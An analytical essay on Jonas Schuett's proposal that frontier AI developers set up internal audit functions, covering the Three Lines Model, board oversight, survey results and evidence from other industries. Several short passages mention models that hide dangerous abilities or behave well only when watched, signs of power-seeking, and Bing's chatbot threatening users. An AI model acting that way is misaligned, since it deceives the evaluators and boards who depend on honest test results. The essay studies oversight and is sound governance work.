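# Jonas Schuett's argument that AGI labs need an internal audit function

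## What internal audit is and where it sits in a company

Internal audit is the part of a company that checks whether the company manages its risks properly. It reports its findings to the board of directors, independently of the executives who run the business. Most listed companies have such a team. Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, argues that the companies building the most advanced AI need one too. He first made the case in a preprint, *AGI labs need an internal audit function* (2023), and then in a heavily revised article, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, published in the journal *Risk Analysis* in October 2024. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day.) In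 both, Schuett proposes borrowing an existing corporate institution, so the merits of his proposal depend a good deal on how that institution works.

People use "internal audit" in two senses. Loosely, it means any audit that a company's own staff carry out. Schuett always uses the narrower sense from corporate governance, in which it means a specific team, the internal audit function, that evaluates the company's risk management, its controls (the measures that keep risks within bounds) and its governance. The team gives the board *assurance*, which is an independent, evidence-based judgement on whether those arrangements are adequate and effective. Its head, the chief audit executive, answers to the board, usually through a committee of directors called the audit committee.

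The team does not have to be made up of employees. Under the *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's main association, a company may contract the whole job out to another firm. The work still counts as internal audit because it serves the company's own board.

The proposal by Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* is an example of the looser sense. They want a dedicated team of employees to audit an AI system while their colleagues are still developing it, and to check it against the company's declared ethical principles before launch. Outsiders can often only feed a model inputs and look at the outputs, whereas employees can also examine the training data and intermediate versions. The company might even abandon the product because of the findings.

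Staff at an AI company might look for ways to misuse an unreleased model and report to the head of research, or check compliance with the EU's AI Act and report to the legal team. Schuett says these in-house audits are not internal audit in the corporate sense, because the board may never learn of them. The internal auditors he proposes would assess whether the company runs such audits on the right systems and uses good methods.

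Ethics boards and institutional review boards (the committees, mostly at universities, that vet research on human subjects) also differ from internal audit. A review board considers whether a proposed study could harm its participants, and is not responsible for examining the company's governance. A company could set up an ethics board to review risk management independently of the executives, but in 2023 Schuett knew of no company that had done so.

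### The information gap between board and executives

A board is legally responsible for overseeing risk and has real powers, including dismissing the chief executive, but it often lacks information. Many directors are non-executive, meaning they work for the company only part-time and have no management job there. They depend on what the executives tell them, and the executives may have reasons to sound reassuring. Schuett imagines a head of research whose career would benefit from the release of a new model and who plays down its risks to the board. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which one party (here the board) relies on another that knows more and has somewhat different interests.

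Internal audit narrows the gap by giving the board a second line of reporting. Suppose an AI company is about to release a model, and the chief risk officer, the executive in charge of risk management, tells the board that the model is very unlikely to help anyone build a biological weapon. The chief audit executive reports separately on how the risk team reached that estimate, without making a new one. The auditors found that the researchers who built the model also graded the tests, and that nobody tested the final version. The board still does not know how dangerous the model is, but it now knows that the estimate rests on weak evidence, and it can hold up the release until someone repeats the tests properly.

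The auditors' report is of little use if executives can shape it, so the IIA's standards deal at length with who controls the chief audit executive. The board authorises that person's appointment and removal, and approves the audit plan and budget. It should also meet the chief audit executive without management present at least once a year, and preferably every quarter. The chief audit executive must confirm to the board each year that the team is still independent, and disclose any incident that may have compromised its independence. The IIA's warning signs include managers restricting access to data, pressing auditors to change a finding, or cutting the budget until the team can no longer do its work.

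This independence has limits. The auditors answer to the board for their findings, but the chief audit executive often reports to a member of management for administrative purposes. The IIA prefers that this be the chief executive, because access at that level gives auditors the authority to challenge other managers. Senior management is also involved in the chief audit executive's performance review and pay, with input from the board.

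### The Three Lines Model

Many people in a large company deal with risk, including engineers, lawyers, security staff and compliance officers. If nobody divides the work between them, two teams may do the same check, or each may assume the other has done it. The Three Lines Model is the most widely used way to divide this work.

The origins of the three lines model are unclear. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2022) mentions theories that it came from the military, sport or quality control, and traces the first explicit mention to around 2003. The model became popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when regulators started to recommend it. The IIA published its own version in 2013 as the "Three Lines of Defense" and dropped "of Defense" from the name in a revision issued as a position paper (IIA, 2020). It replaced that paper with a new one on 8 July 2026,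 according to its *Statements of Position* page. Mims (2026) writes in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* that the core structure has not changed.

Other writers had mentioned the model in connection with AI before Schuett's 2022 paper, but only briefly. Schuett worked out who would do what.

The first line consists of the researchers who build the models and the managers above them. They create most of the risk and have the main responsibility for managing it. Before a release, they might search databases of past AI incidents for similar failures, train the model further on carefully chosen data, or offer it only through a controlled online interface to make misuse harder. In a research lab, responsibility runs from the project leader up to an executive such as the chief technology officer. Schuett advises against splitting it between several executives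 because that tends to dilute it.

The **second line** consists of risk managers, lawyers and compliance staff, who both support and challenge the researchers. They might draft the company's testing policy, train researchers to follow it, count incidents, and object when a project leader's assessment seems too optimistic. The chief risk officer would typically be accountable for the whole risk management process. The lines are roles and need not match departments. For example, lawyers who only advise on compliance belong to the second line, but those responsible for ensuring it belong to the first. According to Schuett, medium-sized AI labs usually had no dedicated risk team in 2022. They often had safety, ethics or policy teams that could have taken on the work, but he was wary of this because such teams rarely saw risk management as their responsibility.

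Risk managers cannot do the auditors' job because they are part of management and help shape its decisions. The IIA holds that this keeps them from being fully independent of management, whoever they report to.

Internal auditors are the **third line**. They examine the work of the researchers and the risk team, and report shortcomings to the board. As Schuett puts it, "They supervise the supervisors". Before the same release, they might bring in outside experts to attack the model and look for dangers that everyone else had missed. They might look for loopholes in a policy that requires researchers to assess a model's effects on society. They would also check whether the company's three lines work as they should. They may not make management's decisions or vouch for an activity they have recently run.

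Big technology companies already had internal audit teams in 2022, but these often neglected AI's risks to society. Medium-sized labs usually had no such team. Schuett advised the big companies to have their internal audit teams cover AI, and the labs to set up internal audit, which could start with one person. His 2022 paper also covers criticisms of the model and the lack of good studies on whether it works, but he still thought it worth adopting.

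In practice, the second and third lines sometimes overlap. The Internal Audit Foundation, the IIA's research arm, surveyed more than 3,000 audit and risk professionals in late 2025 for *Collaboration Without Compromise*. Of those who answered the question, 72% said their organisation used the model to separate the work of risk functions from that of auditors, close to the 75% in a 2015 survey of internal auditors that Schuett cites. Both surveys drew heavily on people who work in audit, so neither can show how common the model is among companies in general. In the 2025 survey, 32% said their head of internal audit also had second-line duties, most commonly company-wide risk management. Someone in that position cannot credibly audit the risk programme, so the IIA requires another source of assurance for that area, such as an outside reviewer who reports to the board.

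### Combined assurance

Boards rarely rely on internal audit alone for assurance. Compliance staff, quality-control staff and outsiders such as accounting firms may also report to the board. An AI company might add an organisation like METR, which tests models for dangerous capabilities. Schuett regards internal and external auditors as complements. Internal auditors are there all year, can see confidential research and know how the company works. External auditors are further removed from the people they audit, but they usually see the company only at one point in time, and companies may be reluctant to show them sensitive projects.

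More assurance is not always better, because directors can tire of reading overlapping reports, and people who check things separately may all inspect the same area while another goes unexamined. *Combined assurance* means coordinating all these checks, internal and external, so that the board gets one picture without gaps or duplication. One common tool is the assurance map, a grid showing who checks each of the company's main risks. At an AI company, the map might show that the lawyers, an outside auditor and internal audit all examine how the company handles personal data, while no one examines whether a spy could copy the trained model. The chief audit executive could then agree with the lawyers and the outside auditor that they will cover data protection while the internal auditors move to security.

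Under the IIA's standards, the chief audit executive must coordinate with other assurance providers and consider relying on their work. This can save a lot of testing, but internal audit remains responsible for its own conclusions. If it relies on an outside evaluation of a model, it must document its reasons. The IIA tells auditors to consider the provider's methods, competence, reporting relationships and conflicts of interest, so an evaluator that the research division had picked and paid would deserve close scrutiny.

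Few organisations have got far with this. *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026), an IIA newsletter for boards that uses another name for the same idea, reports a survey of nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals by the software company Wolters Kluwer. In the survey, 9% said that their organisation had a mature scheme, while 60% said that theirs was at an early stage or had not started. According to Schuett, a badly implemented Three Lines Model is a common obstacle, because it is hard to coordinate checks when nobody is sure who is responsible for which. An AI lab that starts without an audit team would have to settle those responsibilities first.

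### The profession and its reach

Internal auditors have had to catch up with new technology before. Companies began to automate their accounts in the 1950s, but corporate auditors kept using manual procedures and worked "around the computer", according to a short history of the field by Raji and colleagues. In the 1970s, the Equity Funding Corporation scandal and a new American law, the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, pushed companies to build controls into their accounting systems, and auditors then had to examine those systems directly. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 increased the focus on financial reporting and fraud.

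The IIA dates from 1941 and now has more than 265,000 members. Many internal auditors hold its Certified Internal Auditor title, though the job doesn't require it. The IIA published its current standards on 9 January 2024, and they took effect a year later, so Schuett's preprint draws on the previous edition and the journal article draws on the current one.

The IIA acknowledges that internal audit is not mandatory for every organisation. The law requires it for banks in the European Union, and some stock exchanges require it of the companies they list. It is also common where it is not required. When Schuett reviewed the filings of large American companies for the preprint, all the big technology companies appeared to have internal audit teams, as did chipmakers such as Nvidia and Intel, banks such as Goldman Sachs, and airlines such as Delta. Based on public information available in May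 2023, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not appear to have such teams, although DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, did.

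## The 2023 preprint: why AGI labs should have an audit team and how it would work

Schuett wrote the preprint with these three companies in mind. He calls them "AGI labs" because their stated goal is to build AGI, and he includes Anthropic although it avoided the term in public. He thinks the argument might also hold for Microsoft and Meta, which did similar research. He never sets it out formally, but it comes down to five premises:

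1. The risks from the most capable AI systems are growing, partly because new and possibly dangerous abilities can appear unpredictably as developers make models larger.
2. Some of the labs' methods for managing these risks will have flaws, and some of the flaws will go unnoticed unless someone looks for them.
3. The board may not learn of the flaws, because it depends on the executives for information.
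4. Companies in many other industries already use internal audit to find such flaws and report them to the board.
5. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not appear to have internal audit teams.

He concludes that the labs should each set up such a team, though it is a little unclear how strongly he means this. In the title he writes that labs "need" one, but after weighing the benefits and limitations he says only that they should "seriously consider" setting one up.

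Schuett acknowledges in a footnote that a recent paper had disputed whether abilities appear unpredictably. This matters little to his argument, since a lab's practices could fall behind its models even if progress were smooth. The fourth premise matters much more. Auditors in other industries mostly deal with threats to their own company, such as lawsuits and bad publicity. Schuett is less interested in a lab's financial losses than in harm to large numbers of people, including very unlikely catastrophes. Internal audit is therefore well established for a different kind of risk, and he admits that there was little evidence on how well it would work for the risks he has in mind, a problem he returns to in the 2024 article.

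The argument also depends on a board that wants to hear bad news and will act on it, which Schuett largely takes for granted. If the directors are as keen on a release as the executives, telling them about flaws in the risk assessment will change little.

### The four benefits

The main benefit Schuett claims is better risk management. He wants labs to find weaknesses in their safeguards before anyone gets hurt. Auditors would keep checking whether the lab's practices still suited its latest models, and the board could press the executives to fix any that did not. Fixing them depends on his second benefit, a better-informed board, because auditors have no power to change the practices themselves.

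The third benefit is that an audit team would signal responsibility. The labs were growing from startups into established corporations, and Schuett expected regulators and business partners to hold them to the usual standards of corporate governance. He also saw a legal advantage for executives. If a lab's product harms a user who then sues, the lab may try to recover the money from the executive responsible. An executive who has followed best practice may be able to show that they met their duty of care. Schuett added that the first lab to set up a team would probably get most of the good publicity.

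Finally, whistleblowers could contact the team. Schuett imagines an engineer who becomes convinced that a model shows early signs of seeking power. The research lead wants to release it anyway and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. The engineer could go to the auditors, who do not answer to the research lead's bosses. Because the auditors work for the lab, the engineer would not have to take dangerous technical details outside it. The auditors could report the case to the board or advise the engineer on other options. Schuett concedes that internal auditors do not typically have this role. The team would also be of limited use to an employee whose complaint was about the board.

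### Friction, cost and false security

Schuett discusses five limitations. The 2024 article covers two of them more fully, the lack of evidence and the dependence on the particular people doing the job. The other three are friction, cost and the danger that an audit team makes everyone feel safer than they are.

Audits take up other people's time, and senior researchers may resist them because they fear what the auditors will find. Audits can also delay releases. Schuett's example is GPT-4, which OpenAI launched in March 2023 after six months of safety research, risk assessment and further work on the model. He welcomes that effort, but thinks an audit team would plausibly have found flaws in some of the risk assessment methods. If the flaws were serious, the auditors would have told the board, which might have started an investigation. Ideally, OpenAI would have improved the methods and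 repeated the assessment, which could have delayed the launch by weeks or months.

Schuett replies that such a delay would be good for society and perhaps for the lab as well, because rushed releases harm companies. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value, or 9%, after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. Microsoft got bad press when its Bing chatbot threatened users. These examples show that haste can harm a company, but by Schuett's own account, both companies already had internal audit teams. Those teams may never have looked at the chatbots, but the examples still suggest that having an audit team is not enough to prevent a rushed launch.

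Schuett does not mention another argument for delay, which is that a launch might speed up AI development elsewhere. OpenAI says in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that it took six months before launching GPT-4 partly because of this worry. The expert forecasters it consulted predicted that waiting another six months would reduce the effect.

OpenAI later cut back on safety testing, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Investing.com in *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Based on eight people familiar with the matter, the newspaper reported that testers had recently had only days to evaluate new models. OpenAI explained that it had automated some of the tests, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*. Schuett suggests two to four weeks for a typical audit, so at that pace an audit of the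 tests would take longer than the tests. The auditors would have to examine the lab's methods between releases, or the board would have to be willing to delay a launch.

How much the delay matters also depends on what else is holding up releases. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). During a pause like that, an audit need not delay releases any further.

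Schuett doesn't estimate the cost of an internal audit team because it depends too much on the lab. The largest expenses would probably be salaries and the initial changes, including consultants and training. An experienced chief audit executive with a large team of certified auditors would cost orders of magnitude more than asking one or two employees to review risk management part-time. Since even the cheaper option would provide some of the benefits, he expects the benefits to exceed the costs in most cases.

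Schuett weakens this reply elsewhere in the preprint by saying that internal auditors should have no other roles, to avoid conflicts of interest. A part-time reviewer who spends the rest of the week on the research team would not meet this requirement. Such a reviewer might still find mistakes, but would lack much of the independence that was supposed to make the auditors' reports worth more than management's. Hiring one would also be a poor signal of responsibility, since any lab could afford to do it.

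An audit team could give people a false sense of security and lead them to relax. Schuett says the team would be one of several layers of defence, and that current best practices probably won't be enough as labs approach AGI. He doubts people at the labs would rely too much on the team, because nobody there would see internal audit as a complete solution.

That may be right about the staff, who can see what the auditors do. Outsiders cannot, yet Schuett counts signaling responsibility to them as a benefit. A regulator who knows only that a lab has an audit team might conclude too much from it. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator of AI models with an interest in audits being useful, lists false confidence and "safety washing" among the possible risks of AI audits in *Theories of Change for AI Auditing*. Schuett's reply does not address false confidence among outsiders.

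### What 51 experts thought

Schuett's proposal had some support from other researchers. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 92 people how far they agreed with 50 statements about what AGI labs should do, and received 51 replies between 26 April and 8 May 2023. Of the respondents, 86% agreed somewhat or strongly that labs should have an internal audit team. The statement described the same kind of team that Schuett proposes.

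Support for internal audit was about average for the survey, in which a mean of 85% of respondents agreed with each statement. When the researchers scored the answers from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), internal audit ranked 36th out of 50.

| Practice | Somewhat or strongly agree | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before release | 98% | 1.90 |
| Outside audits of models | 98% | 1.80 |
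| Board risk committee | 81% | 1.39 |
| Chief risk officer | 79% | 1.38 |
| Outside audits of governance | 86% | 1.34 |
| **Internal audit team** | **86%** | **1.29** |
| Company-wide risk management framework | 57% | 1.00 |
| Average of all 50 statements | 85% | 1.39 |

The respondents preferred tests of models to changes in how companies are run, perhaps partly because they were less familiar with such changes. A quarter of them answered "I don't know" about company-wide risk management frameworks, and the researchers suspect that many had never heard of these frameworks. Nobody gave that answer about internal audit, but the statement included a definition, which may have been all some respondents knew about internal audit.

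Schuett and colleagues chose people to survey for their expertise in AI safety and governance, judged by criteria such as publications and jobs, and also considered who was likely to take part. Of the 51 respondents, 25 worked at AGI labs, a category that in this survey included Microsoft and Meta. Among the 33 who let the researchers publish their names, eleven gave Google DeepMind as their affiliation, one gave Anthropic, and none gave OpenAI.

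Lab employees showed the strongest average support for the 50 practices, but not for internal audit. In the tables of *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, internal audit scored 1.12 among lab employees and 1.55 among respondents from academia and civil society. That would fit with the friction Schuett predicts, since the auditors would examine lab employees' work. But the groups were small and the researchers found no statistically significant difference between them on any statement, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

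It is also easy to agree with a short statement that mentions no drawbacks. Respondents took a median of 11 minutes over the whole survey, or roughly 15 seconds per statement. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* acknowledges that the abstract wording probably raised agreement. The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, later had two evaluators assess the paper. Both rated it highly, but the first warned in *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025) that safety-minded people were probably over-represented. *Unjournal evaluation of "Towards best practices in AGI safety"* includes a comment asking whether respondents would still support outside audits that significantly delayed a product, a question that could also be asked about internal audit.

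Schuett and his co-authors used the results to recommend that labs seriously consider an internal audit function. An evaluator doubted that the results could show that labs needed better risk governance, even if they did. That criticism seems fair. The survey is decent evidence that few people in AI safety objected to the idea in 2023, but it cannot show that an audit team would work. The respondents were mostly AI experts, and the researchers suggest that future surveys include people from other safety-critical industries, such as aviation and nuclear power.

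Participants in a workshop held alongside the survey listed obstacles, including two that the survey's statements had left out: the incentive to race, and the likelihood that a lab would give up profit for safety only if its rivals did too. An internal audit team can tell a board that a release is premature, but it can't stop a competitor from releasing first.

### The blueprint

In the second half of the preprint, Schuett follows the IIA's standards of the time to explain how a lab could set up an audit team and what the team would do. The lab would begin by writing an internal audit charter, which sets out the team's responsibilities, scope, authority and reporting lines. He advises that the team should be able to review all of the lab's risk management, not just certain types of risk, though it would make sense to spend most of its effort on the worst risks, including threats to human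 survival.

The charter should specify the auditors' access in some detail, because they may need to see unreleased models and attend sensitive meetings between senior researchers. If someone denies them access, they can tell the board, which can raise the matter with management. The chief audit executive also keeps senior management informed, but Schuett considers direct reporting to the board essential.

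For most labs, he recommends starting with a chief audit executive and two full-time staff, then growing to three to five full-time staff over the next two years. A lab that grows quickly or builds riskier models might need more. He expects several audits to run in parallel, ideally with at least two people on each, but the initial team could staff only one audit at a time that way.

Labs may find it harder to recruit auditors than to pay them. Schuett wants auditors who understand both internal audit and the most advanced AI models, and who are discreet, curious and careful. He also wants them to share the lab's mission and be able to weigh more rigorous risk management against the benefits lost by delaying a model. This last requirement is a little odd, since it is up to the board to decide whether a delay is worth it.

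Schuett doubts that anyone has all these qualities, so he recommends hiring a mix of experienced auditors and AI governance experts. The auditors would need to learn about AI, and people used to worrying about lawsuits might not grasp how much is at stake. The governance experts would need training in auditing. They would probably be easier to find, but they might learn too slowly or misjudge what is politically feasible inside a company. A lab could also carry out some audits jointly with outside specialists, and the 2025 proposal *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* covers this option in more detail. For the chief audit executive, Schuett thinks that audit experience and a willingness to have difficult conversations may matter more than deep knowledge of AI. He does not expect to find an ideal candidate for that job either, and says he has no advice on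 what to do about it.

The board also needs to know whether it can trust the auditors. The chief audit executive would arrange an internal review of the team's work, for example every year, and an external one every two to three years. Specialist organisations offer external reviews, but Schuett would also accept one or more trusted individuals with the right expertise. The board would receive the results.

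### An audit from start to finish

Auditors divide their work into projects called engagements. Schuett describes four steps (planning, gathering information, assessment and reporting) and warns that they will overlap in practice. Some engagements would be regular, such as a yearly comparison of the lab's methods with best practice elsewhere, and others would follow a tip-off that a policy was not working. The example below follows his procedure, but the lab, the events and the test scores are fictional.

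Suppose a lab plans to release a new model in two months. Its risk team has concluded that the model would give criminals little help breaking into computer networks, and the chief audit executive decides to examine how the team reached that conclusion. Schuett says an audit's objective can be narrow, such as checking compliance with one article of the EU's AI Act, or open-ended, such as finding as many flaws as possible. The executive chooses an open-ended objective but limits the scope to this model and to hacking. Two auditors get three weeks, within Schuett's range of two to four, and some money for an external red team (outsiders who attack a system to find its weaknesses).

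The auditors start by finding out what the risk team was supposed to do and what it actually did. They read the release policy, attend the team's meetings, and interview junior and senior engineers. They also look up how other industries handle similar problems. The policy requires the risk team to give the model 40 hacking tasks and to consult a panel of security experts, but the auditors find that the panel never met because the team ran out of time.

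The auditors then assess whether the risk team's methods work. In Schuett's scheme, a team can fail by overlooking a risk, misjudging its likelihood or severity, accepting too much of it, or not reducing it enough. The auditors suspect a misjudgement. The risk team had reported that the model solved 4 of the 40 hacking tasks, well below the lab's limit of 10. The auditors and the red team repeat the tests, letting the model use ordinary hacking software and try each task several times, as a real attacker would, and it solves 15. The auditors leave the risk team to produce a better estimate.

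Schuett also suggests asking an engineer to break a policy to see whether anyone notices. The engineer tries to publish the model without approval, but the lab's system blocks the attempt and alerts the security team, so this safeguard works.

The auditors also look for the cause of the faulty estimate. Schuett lists many possible causes, including unsuitable methods, too little time or expertise, cognitive biases and pressure to release quickly. He also mentions that a future model might pretend to be safe during testing. In this case, the risk team was short of time and relied on a single method.

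The audit report sets out the objective, scope and findings, and recommends repeating the tests with proper tools and convening the panel. Schuett wants auditors to report good news and pointless procedures too, so it also mentions the successful block and a risk form that engineers have to fill in twice. He says the report can be just an email. The chief audit executive sends it to the audit committee and informs the chief risk officer.

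The chief risk officer accepts the findings, but the head of research wants to keep the release date, and the chief executive agrees. Under Schuett's procedure, a chief audit executive who thinks senior management is accepting too much risk should first discuss it with them. If that fails, the matter must go to the board. The chief executive still wants to keep the date, so the chief audit executive goes to the board, which postpones the release by a month while the risk team repeats its tests.

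## The 2024 journal article: the revised argument, objections and evidence

Schuett left this procedure out of the journal article. He leaves the question of how to set up an audit team in practice to further research, and *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* addressed it in 2025. In place of the procedure, he explains why advanced AI is hard to govern, discusses combined assurance, draws lessons from audits of IT systems and calls for regulation.

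The revised argument also covers more companies than the preprint's. It applies to frontier AI developers, meaning any organisation whose general-purpose models match or exceed the most advanced ones, whether or not it aims to build AGI. Meta, which the preprint mentioned only as a possible extension, is now covered whenever its models meet that standard.

The article keeps three of the preprint's four benefits in its main argument and moves the fourth, signalling responsibility, to the closing pages. Of the five limitations, it keeps friction and the dependence on individuals and drops cost. It also adds a new limitation, capture by senior management. The false sense of security now appears only in a footnote about the concern that, with external audits, being seen to be audited may matter more for a company's legitimacy than the substance of the audit. Schuett says the same might apply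 to internal audit.

Schuett also no longer lists weak evidence as a limitation, which is harder to defend. In the preprint, he warned that studies from other industries measured different benefits from the ones he claimed and might not apply to AI, so his case remained "somewhat speculative". In the article, he cites many of the same studies as research on the value of internal audit, without the warning, and then concludes that the limitations do not outweigh the benefits. He does ask for empirical research once a developer has set up a team, but he does not tell readers that the existing research barely addresses his claims.

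### Five governance challenges

Schuett now starts from five problems with governing frontier AI:

- **Unexpected capabilities.** Dangerous abilities can appear without anyone predicting or noticing them. Users may discover them long after release, or add them by training the model further or connecting it to other software.
- **Deployment safety.** Developers cannot reliably control a released model, and users can get around its safeguards. Many skills are also useful for both good and bad ends, since a model that writes business emails can write fraudulent ones.
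- **Proliferation.** Models spread through online access, publication and theft. Other developers also reproduce popular models, often within one or two years.
- **Risk assessment.** Many of the risks have no precedent, so developers have little historical data and must rely on forecasts.
- **Risk governance.** As far as Schuett could tell from public information, developers had no board risk committee, chief risk officer or internal audit function. OpenAI had a team for catastrophic risks and Google DeepMind had a council mostly concerned with its ethics principles, but neither seemed to have a team responsible for risk as a whole.

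Internal audit would help with some of these much more than others. Auditors cannot recall a model that anyone can download, though they can check whether the company considered this before publishing it. The risk assessment problem supports Schuett's case best, because checking how a company reached a judgement is more useful when the judgement is harder. The risk governance problem adds less than it seems to, because part of it is that developers have no internal audit, which will not trouble a reader who doubts that audit teams are useful.

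### What the auditors could check

The article's most concrete proposal is that auditors should check the company's evaluations, which test whether a model can do something dangerous. Schuett gives four reasons why these evaluations might be misleading.

The company may never have tested for the ability in question. Auditors could examine how it decides which tests to run, and ask the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, what other developers test for.

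The people who build a model often test it too, at least during training, and they have reasons to play down worrying results. Schuett wants auditors to sit in on discussions of the results and challenge biased interpretations. He notes that a separate team sometimes runs more tests before release, using questions the builders have not seen.

Laboratory tests may also be weak evidence of how a model behaves in the real world. Schuett suggests that auditors try to predict later results from a first set, to learn how far to trust such tests.

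Finally, most tests show what a model does but not why. A model that could deceive its testers might hide a dangerous ability or behave well only when watched. Auditors with enough technical skill could test for such deception themselves, perhaps the way Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team looks for weaknesses in the company's own safety methods.

The first two checks are ordinary audit work. An auditor does not need to be a leading AI researcher to notice that nobody tested for a known danger, or that the builders evaluated their own model. The other two are open research problems, and a company able to solve them would presumably want its safety researchers to do so long before an audit. If the auditors develop the company's method for detecting deception, they also risk their independence, and someone else will have to audit that method.

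Schuett also wants auditors to check security. He cites a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, which suggested that frontier developers could not defend themselves against the most capable attackers. Auditors could check the company's compliance with published standards for secure software and hire outsiders to attack its systems.

Internal auditors could also check whether the company follows its own safety framework. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all contained commitments to pause development or deployment if safeguards were inadequate for a model's abilities. A pause would be very expensive, so the people who judge the safeguards have a strong incentive to find them adequate, or to meet the commitments only on paper. Schuett wants auditors to find out whether this is happening, using much the same methods as in the preprint. This seems one of his most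 practical proposals, because the company has already written down its promises. But a company can comply with a weak framework, so Schuett also recommends commissioning audits of whether the framework is adequate.

### Lessons from IT auditing

Schuett asks what AI auditors could learn from IT auditors, who have examined companies' computer systems for decades. Drawing on a 2008 study by Merhout and Havelka, he lists six factors that affect the quality of IT audits and considers what might hinder audits at an AI company.

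| What helps an IT audit | What an AI audit would need | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| An audit methodology | A methodology specific to frontier AI | None exists, and a new one could quickly go out of date |
| Enough time | Time to study the company's tests and safety methods in depth | Pressure to release models quickly |
| Support from senior management | Support from the heads of research, products and risk | Dislike of formal processes, and no legal duty to have an audit team |
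| Prompt and honest answers | Cooperation from safety and governance staff | Divisions between product and safety teams, and no history of working with auditors |
| Help in adapting to reorganisations | More auditors or more time when the company changes | Possible lack of support from management |
| Clear scope and objectives | The same | Risks and safety methods change, so the scope needs frequent updates |

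The most serious obstacle is the lack of an audit methodology. A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with a recognised accounting standard, but most questions about AI safety have no equivalent because the field has not settled on best practices. Schuett argues that developers should support research on audit methods without influencing it, and that everyone who provides assurance should use the same terms and risk thresholds. That may work eventually, but it does not help the first audit team. Its members would probably spend much of their time on security and compliance with the safety framework, where they have something to compare the company with. They would have less basis for judging whether the tests for dangerous abilities are any good, which is where the board most needs help.

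The shortage of qualified people makes this worse, since auditors without an agreed method must rely on their own judgement. Schuett repeats his advice to hire a mix of auditors and AI governance experts, and adds that AI could support the auditors' work, as it already does at other companies. If the auditors used their own company's models, they would be relying on the systems whose safety is in question.

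### Evidence from other industries

The studies Schuett cites are respectable, but they address different questions from his. In *Are Internal Audits Associated with Reductions in Perceived Risk?*, Carcello, Eulerich and colleagues (2020) compared audited business units with similar unaudited units of the same company. The heads of the audited units reported a greater fall in risk and improvement in performance. Comparing units within one company is a good design because it rules out differences between companies and between years.

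Even so, the study measures risk as perceived by the managers of the audited units. They may have reported less risk because risk fell, or because the audit gave them a false sense of security, which Schuett considered in the preprint but did not expect to be a major issue. Auditors also tend to pick units that look risky, and some of those would have improved without an audit, although the matching should reduce this problem.

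Jiang, Messier and Wood used financial results instead of opinions in *The Association between Internal Audit Operations-Related Services and Firm Operating Performance*. They matched a 2010 survey of chief audit executives with the accounts of 268 listed companies outside the financial industry. They measured how much each audit team worked on the company's operations, for example by looking for inefficiencies or advising on strategy. Companies above the median on this measure had a return on net operating assets about 4.5 percentage points higher than the rest, a large difference given that the sample's median return was 4.6%.

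Every company in Jiang and colleagues' sample already had an audit team, so their study is not evidence for setting one up. They controlled for the previous year's performance and many other factors, but still describe their findings as associations rather than strict causal relations. They also warn that the survey took place in troubled economic times, so the results may not hold in normal ones.

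Jiang and colleagues also found that the link with performance appeared only in companies that compete by cutting costs and improving efficiency. They found no significant link in companies that compete through new products and new markets, as they had expected, because audit teams usually lack the skills for such work. This result is awkward for Schuett because frontier AI developers look much more like the second group.

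Jiang and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Lin and others that linked better internal audit to stronger controls over companies' financial reporting. Ege's *Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?* (2013) is more relevant to Schuett's concern about executives who mislead the board. Ege found less management misconduct at companies with better internal audit, after controlling for the quality of the board and the external auditor. This is encouraging, but a well-run company may have both good auditors and honest managers without one causing the other.

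These studies measure profits, accounting errors and misconduct, not anything like the risk of a catastrophe. Those outcomes vary enough between companies for researchers to compare them. There may be no past AI catastrophes to compare, so a similar study could not show whether auditors had made one less likely. Researchers could at least test an intermediate step, such as whether auditors find flaws in evaluations that others miss and whether the company then fixes them.

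According to Jiang and colleagues, when the Nasdaq stock exchange proposed requiring its listed companies to have internal audit, 13 of the 16 letters it received opposed the idea. One of the main complaints was too little evidence that the benefits justified the cost.

### What went wrong at banks

Schuett mentions criticism of the Three Lines Model by Arndorfer and Minto and by Leech and Hanlon, but does not go into it. He responds by quoting Davies and Zhivitskaya (2018), who call the model the "most carefully articulated" risk management system so far in *Three Lines of Defence*. This compares the model with the alternatives, and the model could be the best available and still fail often. Davies and Zhivitskaya also write that boards and senior managers failed to consider the risks of their strategies before the financial crisis, and an audit team would depend on boards and senior managers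 to act on its findings.

Arndorfer and Minto (2015), in *The "four lines of defence model" for financial institutions*, identify four weaknesses in the three lines of defence model. The people who take risks, the first line, are paid for making money, not for controlling risk. Risk managers formally report to the board, but they deal with senior management every day and may come to share its views. They may also lack the expertise to challenge the first line, whose staff are better paid and more senior. Internal auditors may misjudge which parts of the company are riskiest and audit the wrong ones.

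Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at Société Générale, held unauthorised positions for more than a year. Several departments asked about irregularities in his trades, but he gave them false answers and nobody pressed him hard enough. The same could easily happen at an AI company, where a risk manager who has to question the company's best researchers about a new model is in much the same position as the staff who questioned Kerviel.

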